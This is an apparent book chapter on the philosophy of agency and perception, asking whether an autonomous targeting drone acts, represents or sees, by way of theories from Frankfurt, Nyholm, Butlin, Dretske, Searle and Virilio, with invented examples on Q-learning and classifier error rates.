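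An autonomous drone seems to guide itself in much this sense. If a gust pushes it to the right of its target, the software steers it left. A drone flown by a pilot is closer to the spider on strings, because the pilot makes the important corrections.

But Frankfurt did not think that a creature guides every self-correcting movement in its body. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen because a mechanism in her body adjusts them, not because she does. This line is hard to draw in a drone. The software that keeps the drone level in the wind looks like the mechanism that controls the pupils, but the software that steers it at a tank does the same sort of thing with a camera. So the drone guides either all of the movements that its parts correct or none of them.

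We cannot tell which from Frankfurt's account. He says that a movement is an action when the spider guides it, but this helps only if we already know what makes the guidance the spider's. Tomczyk (2024) warns in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that every definition of agency risks this kind of circularity, because "doing something" already seems to presuppose someone who does it.

On a generous reading, the drone at Zaporizhzhia guided its approach to the gas station, but it did not guide itself into the wall. Even if the drone acted, the collision was something that happened to it, as tripping happens to a soldier.

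### Agents at a level of description

Computer scientists use the word "agent" much more freely than philosophers do. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Tomczyk quotes, applies it to anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This definition includes thermostats. Facal (2026), reporting on a symposium on agency in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, writes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act, without examining how that is possible.

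*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. Under this account, an agent does not need free will, mental states or responsibility. The paper also allows for "mind-less morality", in which an agent is evil if one of its actions crosses a set threshold, whether or not anybody could hold it responsible.

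A drone can easily be interactive and autonomous in these senses. Each camera frame can alter its course, and a timer can switch it from cruising to searching without outside prompting. Adaptability is harder to satisfy, because if the developers freeze the network before launch, the drone's rules stay the same until it explodes.

Floridi and Sanders hold, however, that something is an agent only at a *level of abstraction*, meaning relative to the features an observer has chosen to consider. Suppose that the developers retrain a drone's software every week on pictures from earlier attacks. Three observers could then describe its rules differently and all be right. Someone who follows a single flight sees fixed rules. Someone who follows the weapon all summer sees that plastic sheeting fools it in July but not in August, so its rules seem to have changed. Someone who reads the training code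 sees a fixed procedure for adjusting numbers, so for her the rules have stayed the same and only the state has changed.

Agency can still be real if it is relative in this way, just as cars have speeds even though speed is relative to a frame of reference. But we can't say whether the drone is an agent until somebody specifies which features count. In the example, the system that adapts over the summer includes the people who retrain it, so it would be odd to credit any one drone with their work.

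The choice of features can also favour either side. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how human moral agents differ from computers. Figà-Talamanca objects in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that an octopus's tentacles meet all three conditions. To say that the octopus acts but its tentacles do not, we need a further condition, just as Frankfurt needed one to distinguish what a person does from what her pupils do.

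Floridi has maintained that acting does not require a mind. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* announces a lecture in which he describes AI as a new kind of agency that is effective but has no understanding or intention.

### From Pettit's robot to a responsible agent

The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a simple robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape. It keeps moving until it finds one, then puts it in a bucket. Pettit considers this a simple case of agency because the robot pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings.

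Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, builds a ladder of more demanding kinds of agency on this example. He has no objection in principle to Anscombe's and Davidson's approach, but he thinks that with machines it is better to ask first what functions they can perform. He defines four kinds, each of which a system may have only within some limited domain, such as traffic:

- *Basic agency* is the pursuit of goals on the basis of representations of the surroundings.
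- *Principled agency* is the pursuit of goals in the same way, but within rules that forbid some ways of reaching them, as a footballer tries to score without using her hands.
- *Supervised and deferential agency* is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over, as a referee can stop a player.
- *Responsible agency* adds the ability to understand criticism of what one does, and to defend it or change it in the light of principles.

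A self-driving car has a destination, a model of the road, and traffic rules to follow, and a person in the car or the company's engineers can intervene. Nyholm therefore credits it with supervised and deferential agency, but not responsible agency, because it cannot discuss the reasons for what it does. He compares it to a small child, who can also pursue goals and follow her parents' rules before she can argue about them, though a child can do so in many more domains.

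Nyholm puts military robots at the same level of agency as the car, because commanders set their goals and can stop using them, or have engineers change them, if the results are unsatisfactory. That seems right for many robots but not for the drone at Zaporizhzhia. Nobody could stop it or take over once it was flying without an antenna, and after it exploded, nothing was left to withdraw or update. Its makers could change only the next drone, so they supervised the weapon's design rather than this drone in flight. By Nyholm's definition, the drone had at most principled agency, and only if some rule limited how it pursued its goal. The edge of a search area might be such a rule. The drones at Bakhmut, which were reportedly meant to kill everything they saw, had hardly any other rule.

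Cutting the radio link therefore moves a drone down the ladder, because the drone gains autonomy only in the engineering sense and loses the only party who could judge what it does.

### Goals that come from training

Perhaps the robot in Pettit's example has no goal of its own and only performs a function for somebody who wants the objects in the bucket. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that some machines have goals in a stronger sense because of how they learned to do what they do. He is writing about minimal agency, which is the pursuit of a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings, and makes no claim about intentions or experience.

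He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that action requires learning. Suppose a bird pecks at pellets of various colours and finds that the red ones taste good. Some state of its visual system already correlates with red pellets. Through learning, that state comes to cause pecking, partly because it correlates with red pellets. Dretske took this to be behaviour governed by thought. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures, and a plant called the scarlet gilia must have one that correlates with the height of summer, when its flowers change colour. But neither has learned its response, so neither acts on Dretske's theory.

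Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions for agency are too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories. Certain patterns inside it correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" in response to them because of that correlation. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it is not trying to bring anything about. It performs a function, like a heart, which is not an agent either.

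What AlexNet lacks is related to its training by supervised learning, in which the feedback is the correct answer for each picture and the network's answer does not affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a score, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. To score well over time, it must learn to take actions that bring no immediate reward but make a later one possible.

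One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action the system moves that estimate in the direction of an error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that discounts later rewards. Suppose a simulated drone's target is behind an apartment building. The drone can climb, and from above the roof it can dive at the target for a reward of 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update changes an estimate by half the error. On the first successful run, climbing earns nothing and leads to a situation whose estimated value is still 0, so the estimate for climbing stays at 0. The dive earns 10, so its estimate rises to 5. On the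 second run, the error for climbing is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The system has learned to climb as a means to the dive, although climbing itself has never earned a reward.

Butlin concludes that something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, as a result of learning that is sensitive to their consequences. Engineers often stop training a system before deploying it, but Butlin holds that such a system is still an agent because its earlier learning explains what it does.

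The problem for the Zaporizhzhia drone's agency is the kind of training its network had, not that the network was fixed at launch. A classifier trained on labelled images is in the same position as AlexNet. The steering rule helps the drone reach its target, but if programmers wrote it, it resembles Butlin's example of a robot programmed to run efficiently through one particular maze. That robot's movements serve an end, but it did not learn to make them. In a drone built like this, one part was trained and another steers it toward the target. Butlin requires learning and useful steering to come together in a single process, so on his view the drone is not even a minimal agent.

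If developers trained the steering by reinforcement instead, the answer would change, even if the drone's flight looked the same. Butlin goes further and accepts that if developers used labelled examples to train a second system to copy everything the first does, only the original would be an agent. This is because only the original's training was sensitive to consequences.

This is hard to believe as a description of what a machine is doing now, but easier to believe as an explanation of why it does it. Such explanations often refer to the past. A biologist who says that the heart is for pumping blood, for example, relies on the heart's history. Still, someone standing under the two drones might reasonably think that either both are attacking or neither is. Butlin leaves applying the test to animals for later work, which could be difficult because much of what a web-building spider does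 comes more from inheritance than from learning.

### Having something at stake

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that most definitions of agency are too loose. They are enactivists, who study cognition as an organism's bodily dealings with its environment rather than as computation on inner symbols. In their view, an agent must define its own individuality, be an active source of what happens between it and its environment (which they call interactional asymmetry), and regulate this activity by norms.

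The usual example is a bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of glucose. Its own chemical processes continually rebuild it and maintain the boundary between it and the water. It uses energy to move, and the glucose is good for it because those processes would stop without food. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it cannot change what it does when conditions threaten to put it out. The tremors of Parkinson's disease show why norms matter. They originate inside the patient, but we do not count them as actions because they do not serve anything that the patient's body or mind is regulating.

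An autonomous drone does badly by this standard. Its designers decided where it begins and ends, and it does nothing to keep itself in existence. It comes closest to meeting the condition of asymmetry, because it draws on its own battery and steers itself, but somebody else charged the battery. Most importantly, its flight succeeds or fails by its users' standard, so missing the tank is bad for them but not for the drone.

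A drone built to destroy itself is not disqualified as an agent for that reason alone, since some animals also die in the course of what they do. The male redback spider somersaults onto the female's jaws while mating, and she often eats him. But until then he has kept himself alive. The drone never regulated anything for its own sake, so its destruction is not a sacrifice. A reusable drone that flew home to recharge would hardly have a better claim to agency, because the rule that sent it home would protect its owner's investment.

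Tomczyk partly answers the obvious objection that the enactivists have confused acting with being alive by pointing out that the three conditions do not mention life. She argues that a person and a tool in constant interaction can form a system that meets them, though the system as a whole is not alive, and she thinks an artificial system might one day meet them too. But she also says that the living person secures the conditions in the system of person and tool, so that example does not show that a drone on its own could meet them.

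The reply is more effective against the claim that an agent must pursue its own survival. A soldier who throws herself on a grenade to save her friends is acting, and so is a man who votes or watches a film. Tomczyk suggests explaining such conduct at the level of the person, who has many goals besides keeping her body alive. That is sensible, but it means that an agent's goal need not be its own survival. The enactivists must then explain why acting for a goal requires having a stake in it. A chess program seems to move its queen even though it has nothing at stake in the game. Their conditions are more convincing as an account of what it takes for anything to matter to a creature than of what it takes to act.

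Enactivists offer an answer to the question that Frankfurt left open. They attribute the guidance to the spider because the spider, unlike its leg or a drone, makes and maintains itself as one thing. This answer may still depend partly on which system the observer chooses to consider. When a cat carries her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten does not act, because the movement comes from its mother. But according to Tomczyk, the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins replies that if we treat the whole family as one system, the movement comes from within it.

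### Six cases compared

Critics often object that functional accounts of agency make everything an agent. The table applies each account to the same six cases. The thermostat is an ordinary one that does not learn, and the drone has a classifier trained on labelled data, a hand-written steering rule and no radio link. The table applies Floridi and Sanders's conditions to machines during a single use.

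| Case | Frankfurt's guidance | Floridi and Sanders | Nyholm | Butlin | Barandiaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it corrects a temperature, not its own movement | No, it does not adapt | Basic at most | No, it has not learned | No |
| Landmine | No | No | None | No | No |
| Heat-seeking missile | Only if its parts' guidance counts as its own | No, it does not adapt | Basic | No, it has not learned | No |
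| Autonomous drone | Only if its parts' guidance counts as its own | No, it does not adapt | Basic, perhaps principled | No, its learning ignored consequences | No |
| Spider | Yes | Yes, if it learns | Basic | Probably, where it learns from results | Yes |
| Soldier | Yes | Yes | Responsible | Yes | Yes |

The objection is much too broad. The landmine is not an agent under any account in the table, because it reacts to one event and corrects nothing. The thermostat qualifies at most for basic agency, and only if we accept that a bent strip of metal represents the temperature.

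The objection does apply to looser views of agency. In *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, Schreiber (2024) proposes understanding agency as "the ability to bring about effects". He denies that this reduces agency to mere causality, since an agent must also be an author of the effects, but he allows that an author can be impersonal, which makes it hard to see why the mine would not count as an agent.

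The rows for the missile and the drone are nearly identical, so these accounts distinguish the two no better than Dennett's intentional stance did. Anyone who says on functional grounds that the Zaporizhzhia drone acted should say the same of the heat-seeking missiles that air forces have fired since the 1950s. Yet few people have thought that those missiles, rather than the pilots, shot down the aircraft.

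The drone still differs from the missile in ways that a yes-or-no answer hides. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes replacing the single question with a profile that rates a system's goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. The drone would score high on direct effect and, in the engineering sense, on autonomy, but close to zero on planning and reasons. This describes the machine better than either "it acted" or "it did not", though a profile does not settle how much of each ability is enough for agency.

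On the accounts considered here, the strongest case for calling the drone an agent is that it has basic agency in Nyholm's sense, which requires it to pursue its goal on the basis of representations. If the label "propane tank" does not represent anything in the world, the drone only reacts to patterns of light, and there is no more reason to say that it acts than that the thermostat does.

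## Sensing, perceiving and interpreting

Someone who says that an autonomous drone saw a fuel tank may mean only that light from the tank reached its camera, as it might reach a roll of film. She may mean that the drone detected a pattern, as a heat-seeking missile detects hot exhaust against a cold sky. She may mean that something inside the drone represented the object as a fuel tank, and so would have been wrong if the object had been a shed. Or she may mean that the drone understood what a fuel tank is, which includes knowing that an empty tank is still a tank, that a tank painted on a billboard is not one, and that somebody will lose money if a tank explodes.

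The drone certainly registers light and detects patterns, but nothing in its software suggests that it understands anything about fuel. Whether it has representations is harder to judge, and without them it lacks even basic agency in Nyholm's sense.

### When an internal state can be wrong

Fred Dretske, whose theory of action was Butlin's starting point, also gave an influential account of representation, on which a state represents something when it has the function of indicating that thing. For example, the pointer on a car's fuel gauge moves with the fuel level, so its position carries information about the fuel. Because the pointer is there to indicate the fuel, it is wrong if it sticks at half as the tank runs dry. The car's weight also carries information about the fuel, but nobody says that it misrepresents the fuel when someone fills the boot with bricks, because indicating fuel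 is not its function.

Dretske treated error as the test of representation. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes him as writing that "the capacity to get things wrong" helps to define what he was trying to explain. Suppose that a state stood for whatever causes it, and that both propane tanks and, occasionally, sheds cause the state that the software labels "propane tank". The state would then stand for tanks-or-sheds, and a drone that dived at a shed would have made no error. Because the state could never be wrong, representing a thing would be no different from merely reacting to it. *Covariance II*, a book chapter on Jerry Fodor's theory of mental representation, raises the same difficulty about a state that both dogs and cats cause.

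The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. She applies a representation that stands for cats to paper, and that mismatch is the error. The mismatch seems to be of the same kind when a drone's software labels a shed "propane tank", but something has to make that label stand for propane tanks.

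For animals, many philosophers look for the answer in evolution or learning. Dretske discussed a marine bacterium whose tiny internal magnets align it with the earth's magnetic field, steering it down towards the oxygen-free water it needs. A bar magnet held nearby can send it the wrong way. As Feser (2010) explains, this looks like misrepresentation if the function of the bacterium's state is to indicate oxygen-free water. But Dretske saw that the function could also be to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. In that case the state is accurate, because the bar magnet did change the field's direction, though the bacterium may die as a result. Stich objects to Dretske's theory because, where it is unclear what a state is supposed to indicate, it is equally unclear when the state is in error.

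The same doubt applies to the drone. Its state may be there to indicate propane tanks, or to indicate anything that looks like the pictures somebody labelled "propane tank", which would include some sheds. But we can ask the drone's developers, who wanted it to detect tanks. The drone's label therefore has a more definite meaning than the bacterium's state, because people with definite purposes gave the label its function.

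According to Scaruffi's *The Nature of Consciousness*, Dretske distinguished maps, gauges and natural systems. A map's symbols have no power of their own to represent. A gauge's readings depend causally on what they indicate, but people supply its function. Natural systems, such as animals, have functions that nobody gave them. A trained network is hard to classify because its inner patterns acquire their functions through learning, as the bird's do in Dretske's example of the coloured pellets. But the bird learns from how the pellets taste, while the network learns from labels that people attached, which puts it closer to the gauge.

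Dretske himself was sceptical about machines. Beckermann quotes a 1985 lecture in which Dretske said that machines and dogs can pick up and respond to meaningful signs, but that the meaning of the signs does not explain what they do. A dog trained to sniff out marijuana responds to an internal sign of marijuana but, on this view, need not have any thought about the drug. Training a drone weakens the argument somewhat, because the past connection between an inner pattern and tanks helps to explain why that pattern now makes the drone dive, although people chose the connection.

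If Dretske's account of representation is right, the label "propane tank" represents something, and the drone can meet the condition for basic agency. This is a modest achievement, because the metal strip in a thermostat also has the function of indicating the temperature and so represents it in the same sense. The drone is not a different kind of thing just because its label represents something much more specific.

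### Borrowed intentionality

Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean the property of being about something, as a belief can be about a tank. It has no special connection with intending. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) noted that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature. He held that the door does not literally understand anything, and thought we talk this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we extend our own intentionality to them.

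In Searle's best-known argument, a man who knows no Chinese is locked in a room. People pass him Chinese writing, and he uses an English rule book to match the symbols by shape and pass other symbols out. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not know that they are answers, or that the writing is about a man and a hamburger. The man does everything a computer running the same program would do, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

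We can imagine a room like this for the drone. A clerk receives long columns of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to a manual, and writes 0.83 in the seventh box on a form. The numbers describe a gas station, and the seventh box is for propane tanks. The clerk doesn't know this, or what the form is for.

The usual reply is that the clerk is only part of the system, and the system as a whole might understand what she does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and walk outside, and he would still not understand Chinese. Other critics thought a computer would have a better claim to understanding if it had a camera and could move about, as a drone can. But the clerk would still only be handling numbers, with more coming in from the camera and some of hers going out to a motor.

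This shows, at most, that the drone does not understand what a tank is. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the drone perceives a tank, because perceiving seems to require less than understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a sophisticated robot might have beliefs like a dog's without understanding language. A dog can see a ball and chase it but can't follow a story about a ball. Searle's argument does not rule out such a machine, though the drones in Ukraine are far from being one.

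Daniel Dennett agreed that machines borrow their intentionality from people, but denied that people are any different. He imagined an American vending machine built to accept quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where a local coin made from the same stock sets off exactly the same internal state. That coin counted as a fake in America, but if the owners in Panama installed the machine to accept it, the coin is now genuine and the quarter is the fake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that our own states likewise get their meaning from what natural selection fitted them to do, and that there is no deeper fact about what they mean.

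We don't need to decide between Searle and Dennett in the drone's case. Suppose a water company buys the software after the war and uses it to find old water cylinders, which the software labels "propane tank". The same response to the same cylinder was an error in July but is now a success. Searle and Dennett would both say that the purposes of the people using the software made the difference.

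### An invented search for ten tanks

The numbers in this example are invented. A drone flies over an industrial district in which its camera picks out 1,000 objects, 10 of them fuel tanks. The software flags 90% of the tanks, and it wrongly flags 2% of everything else. So it flags 9 tanks and misses one. Two per cent of the other 990 objects is 19.8, so it also flags about 20 sheds, skips and water butts. The share of its flags that are right is

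(0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.02 × 990) ≈ 0.31

or about 31%. Yet the software has sorted almost 98% of the 1,000 objects correctly, and a salesman could truthfully say so.

Most of the flags are wrong because there are so many more chances to mistake something else for a tank than there are tanks to find. This means that the same software can be reliable in one place and nearly useless in another. It also means that developers can make the flags more trustworthy by raising the threshold, at the price of missing more tanks. Suppose that a stricter threshold catches 70% of tanks and wrongly flags only 0.5% of other things:

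| Case | Tanks flagged | Other things flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district, 10 tanks among 1,000 objects | 9 | About 20 | 31% |
| The district, with the stricter threshold | 7 | About 5 | 59% |
| A fuel depot, 200 tanks among 1,000 objects, original threshold | 180 | 16 | 92% |
| A suburb, 1 tank among 1,000 objects, original threshold | 0.9 on average | About 20 | 4% |

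A score of 0.83 is misleading for the same reason. It looks like an 83% chance that the object is a tank, but a network's scores often do not match real frequencies even on its developers' test pictures. Suppose the scores do match, and that half the objects in those pictures were tanks. Then a score of 0.83 was about five times as common among tanks as among other objects. In the district, where there are 99 other objects for every tank, about 20 other objects would get that score for every tank that did, so only about 5% of the objects with that score would be tanks. For 31% of all flags to be correct, objects with higher scores would have to be tanks much more often.

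As with the drones in Ukraine, people chose the category, training pictures, threshold and area before launch, and the machine determined in flight which objects met the standard and which of those to attack. By choosing the district, the user also fixed the proportion of tanks among the objects there. Much also depends on whether the developers programmed the drone to attack the first object it flags, which would probably not be a tank, or to search the whole district and then attack the object with the highest score.

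If interpreting a scene means working out what the things in it should count as, people did most of the interpreting, and the drone applied the result. But they did so without full knowledge. Nobody can tell by inspecting a large network which sheds it will flag as tanks. Its developers chose the materials it learned from, but they had to accept the resulting standard for telling tanks from other things, which is seldom exactly the one they had in mind.

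### Whose mistake it is

Suppose the drone dives at a shed. This is an unintended engagement, a strike on a target that the user did not intend. The false label was in the drone, so we can say that the drone made a mistake, much as we can say that the gauge was wrong. But calling something a mistake often also implies that somebody should have done better, which we don't expect of a gauge.

Who made the mistake, in this fuller sense, depends on why the shed got a high score. If the training pictures showed tanks only in concrete yards, and the network learned to respond to concrete, the developers trained it badly. If the user sent software meant for fuel depots into a suburb, she should have known better. If the shed's owner had disguised it, as people in Zaporizhzhia disguise propane tanks, perhaps nobody on the attacking side was careless.

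It is also possible that nobody was mistaken. If the developers had measured the 2% and the user had accepted it, they had allowed for hitting a shed. A soldier who fires at a shed because she thinks it is a fuel tank has a false belief about the shed, which explains her shot and may partly excuse it. The drone's user had no belief about the shed, only one about the odds, which may well have been true. So neither she nor anyone else can say afterwards that they mistook the shed for a tank.

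### Images that nobody looks at

The German filmmaker Harun Farocki used the term *operational images* for pictures that are part of a process, made to guide it rather than to be looked at. In *Eye/Machine*, a series of video installations from the early 2000s, he collected pictures from cameras in guided missiles and on industrial robots. An autonomous drone's camera frames are an unusually pure case, because they are grids of numbers that become pictures only if somebody displays them on a screen.

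The larger American drones also use images to guide weapons, but people watch those images closely, whereas nobody watches the images from a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia. In *Drone Vision*, Greene (2015) counts 185 soldiers, analysts and contractors behind a strike that killed a grandmother in Pakistan. He asks what the drone sees or wants as a deliberate figure of speech, to draw attention to these people and their equipment.

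Farocki's term describes what the drone's images are for, and leaves open whether the drone perceives. The absence of anyone on board to look at the pictures doesn't show that nothing on board perceives, because there is no one inside a soldier's head looking at pictures either. Human sight can also guide movement without the person knowing what she sees. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied a woman with brain damage who could not say which way a slot was turned but could post a card through it without difficulty.

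### Who chose the categories

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Lucy Suchman distinguishes two things that armies call accuracy: hitting the assigned target and choosing the right target. She argues that claims about precision usually concern only the first, and that hitting targets more reliably cannot make up for choosing the wrong ones.

Her main example is Project Maven, an American programme launched in 2017 to automate the labelling of drone video. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025), she reports that people labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, to make its first training data. Reporters mentioned an "ISIS pickup truck" as one of the objects. A camera can record the shape of a pickup truck, but not who it belongs to. Engineers nevertheless call such labels "ground truth". Suchman objects that armies treat their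 data as signals the world gives off, when people have decided what to record and how to sort it.

The categories also affect whether anyone can discover the errors. Suchman cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism for American strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the Bureau listed 52 as high-profile targets, 190 as children and 534 as civilians, and could list the remaining 2,565 only as "other". Greene adds that American military documents classed all men of military age who were killed as terrorist collaborators, even if they weren't the intended targets. Developers can't measure how often their software wrongly flags a man as a militant if the records count every man of military age who is killed as one. The example could give its invented 2% only because it assumed that someone could check.

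Suchman's argument is stronger for "militant" than for "propane tank", since anybody with access to the gas station can check what is in the cylinder. The software in Zaporizhzhia may have been quite good at recognising propane tanks, but correctly recognising a tank at a city gas station would not show that it was a proper target.

One reply is that people also perceive through learned categories. Recruits learn to distinguish armoured vehicles by studying pictures that somebody else has labelled. People also see what they expect to see. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, American forces watched a group of people on video, took them for a threat and killed 23 unarmed civilians. Robert Work, the American official who announced Project Maven, later argued that people misidentify targets all the time, and that there is a moral duty to find out whether machines would do so less often.

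This seems to answer the claim that a machine with ready-made categories cannot perceive, since that claim would imply that recruits cannot perceive either. It does less to defend the machine's categories. Suchman takes Uruzgan as evidence that such situations are too uncertain for anyone to specify in an algorithm. That conclusion is too quick, because whether machines or soldiers make fewer errors depends on the kind of target. Machines may well make fewer errors with fuel tanks, but there is little reason to expect this with insurgents. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, conceded in 2017 that machine learning has trouble with terrorism because terrorism is rare and the algorithms need many examples.

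Unlike the drone's software, a soldier can also form new categories during a mission. If she has learned to look for fuel tanks and notices one with a door and curtains, she can recognize it as a tank that someone has turned into a home and hold her fire, even if she has never thought of such a thing before. The software can only give the object a lower score for "fuel tank", and it will still classify the object as one if the score is above the threshold.

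### From the label to the attack

Writers on drones often move quickly from sensing to acting. In *The Testimony of Drones*, Richardson quotes Paul Virilio's remark that the eye's function is that of a weapon, and writes that "the drone can act on what it knows", whether by adjusting its position or by killing. In *Non-human Sensing*, Garrett and McCosker (2017) put quotation marks around "see", but want to take the drone's "semi-subjectivity" seriously. They describe a small drone in Iceland that sped away from its pilot, past the 500-metre limit in its software. They say they were less interested in the cause than in having imagined the drone as an agent.

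A soldier can recognise a tank and do nothing, but an autonomous drone set to attack dives at an object once its label scores high enough, unless another object scores higher. Ruth Millikan calls a state that both describes the world and directs behaviour a *pushmi-pullyu representation*, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle books. A hen's food call both signals food to her chicks and brings them running. The drone's label similarly both identifies an object as, say, a propane tank and directs the drone to attack it.

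The label has this second half only because people connected it to the steering. In a program that counts warehouse stock, the same label would lead to a number on a list. So a student who once drew rectangles around propane tanks for a public image collection has taken no part in an attack, even if a developer later uses her pictures. But the developer who puts "propane tank" on a drone's target list has decided what will count as a target, like someone who tells a gunman to shoot whoever comes out of a certain door. If the drone then strikes, his decision was part of the attack, even though he made it months earlier and had no particular tank in mind.

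The drone selects one tank over another much later, and nothing on board separates that selection from the attack. If a drone of this kind ever acts, the selection is part of what it does. Otherwise, the selection is a late stage of what its developers and user did, like a heat-seeking missile turning after the pilot has fired.

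## Subjects and objects

If the drone itself selects a tank, it seems to be more than an object that people use. Theorists of technology often ask whether such machines have become subjects. The question has no single answer, because people use "subject" and "object" to draw at least four distinctions: between a doer and the thing acted on, between a knower and the thing known, between someone who has an experience and what they experience, and between someone we owe respect and something we may simply use. A machine could be a subject in one of these senses and an object in the others.

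### Four distinctions

Grammar separates doers from things acted on. In "the drone killed three people", the drone is the subject and the people are the object. Bishop, in *Glass/ Dust/Bomb (After Paul Virilio)*, thinks sentences like this lead easily to ideas of agency, will and consciousness. But "the frost killed the tomatoes" has the same grammar, and nobody thinks frost has a will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the thing acted on a *patient*, and the drone is certainly one, since people launch it, jam it and fool it with plastic sheeting. Whether the drone is also a doer in a fuller sense than frost depends on the account of action. On the standard account it is not, and on Nyholm's it has basic agency or a little more.

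The modern idea of the subject as a knower comes mostly from Descartes. In the *Meditations* (1641), he tried to doubt everything he could. He might be dreaming the fire in front of him, and a demon might be deceiving him about arithmetic, but he could not doubt that he was thinking, because doubting is a way of thinking. So he knew himself first, as a thing that thinks, and the rest of the world was something for him to know. Kant added in 1781 that knowledge requires more than a stream of impressions. Someone who sees a tank from the front and then from the side must be able to connect the two views as her own and think of them as views of one tank.

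A drone's software can also track the tank from one frame to the next. Its label for the tank can be wrong, as a fuel gauge can. But the drone cannot wonder whether the label is right, and nothing on board treats the label as its own opinion. It seems more accurate to say the drone carries information about the tank than to say it knows anything.

To explain what a subject of experience is, most philosophers now start from Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). A bat finds insects by sonar. Nagel argued that we could learn everything about how the sonar works and still not know what using it is like for the bat. On his view, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and we can grasp what that is like only from a point of view similar to its own.

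Like a camera bolted to a lamp post, a drone has a point of view in the photographer's sense, because its camera faces the gas station from a certain height and angle. Nagel was confident that bats have experiences because they are mammals, and so fairly close relatives of ours. We can't prove that a drone's computer has no experiences, any more than we can prove it of a washing machine, but we have no comparable reason to think that there is something it is like to be a small computer multiplying numbers.

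Kant is also the main source for the distinction between persons, whom we must respect, and things, which we may use. In the *Groundwork* (1785), he wrote that we can replace anything that has a price with something of equal value, whereas a person has dignity and no equivalent. A mass-produced Molniya has a price in this sense, and its makers expect to lose it. Anyone who shoots one down wrongs at most its owner. Kant thought that people have dignity because they can govern themselves by reason, which is autonomy in the ethical sense. Other philosophers, following Jeremy Bentham, think any creature that can suffer has some claim on us, which includes dogs but excludes drones because they cannot suffer.

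Something can be a subject in one of these senses but not in others. A newborn baby has experiences and a claim to respect, but knows very little and hardly acts. A soldier under anaesthetic is not acting, knowing or experiencing anything in particular, yet it would be murder for her surgeon to kill her. So an engineer who shows that a drone tracks objects well has shown something about how it gathers information, but not that it experiences anything or that anybody should care what happens to it.

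### Virilio and the objects that perceive us

Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French theorist of war and technology, is often quoted for the claim that objects now perceive us. According to Mariutti's *O enigma de Paul Virilio* (2024), he took it from the painter Paul Klee, who allegedly said in the 1920s, "Now objects perceive me." Virilio opened a chapter of *La Machine de vision* (1988) with the remark. He thought it had once sounded almost like a joke but was now plain fact, because computers could use cameras to recognise shapes and interpret what was happening around them.

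Virilio called this *vision sans regard*, sight without a gaze. The machine builds its picture mathematically and can pass it to another machine without displaying it. Armitage (2026) explains in *Vision Machine* that such images are often no longer meant for human eyes, which led Virilio to ask whether the viewer was disappearing. Virilio also predicted a kind of mechanical imagination that would completely exclude human beings.

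The first half of this describes the drone at Zaporizhzhia, whose camera frames nobody watched, remarkably well for 1988. The prediction about exclusion has been less accurate. Mariutti objects that people actively train image-recognition systems and that nothing suggests they will stop. The Ukrainian investigators who examined the drone's computer were not completely shut out either.

In one of the four senses, Virilio's claim is partly true. If the software has a category for people, someone who walks past the gas station becomes a thing detected, and a label stored on board stands for her. Mariutti points out that seeing also involves memory and prediction. To cross a busy road, we have to remember where the cars are and estimate where they will be. Software that follows a moving truck from frame to frame does something similar. This is a modest sort of perception, and Virilio seems to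 have had it in mind when he later gave the example of an automatic door that sees him and interprets his approach. His example need not conflict with what Searle said about automatic doors, provided that Virilio's door only detects people and does not know or experience them.

In the other senses, the claim is false or irrelevant. There is no evidence that the drone has any experience of what it detects. It acts on people, but so did catapults. Being able to detect people does not entitle a machine to our respect.

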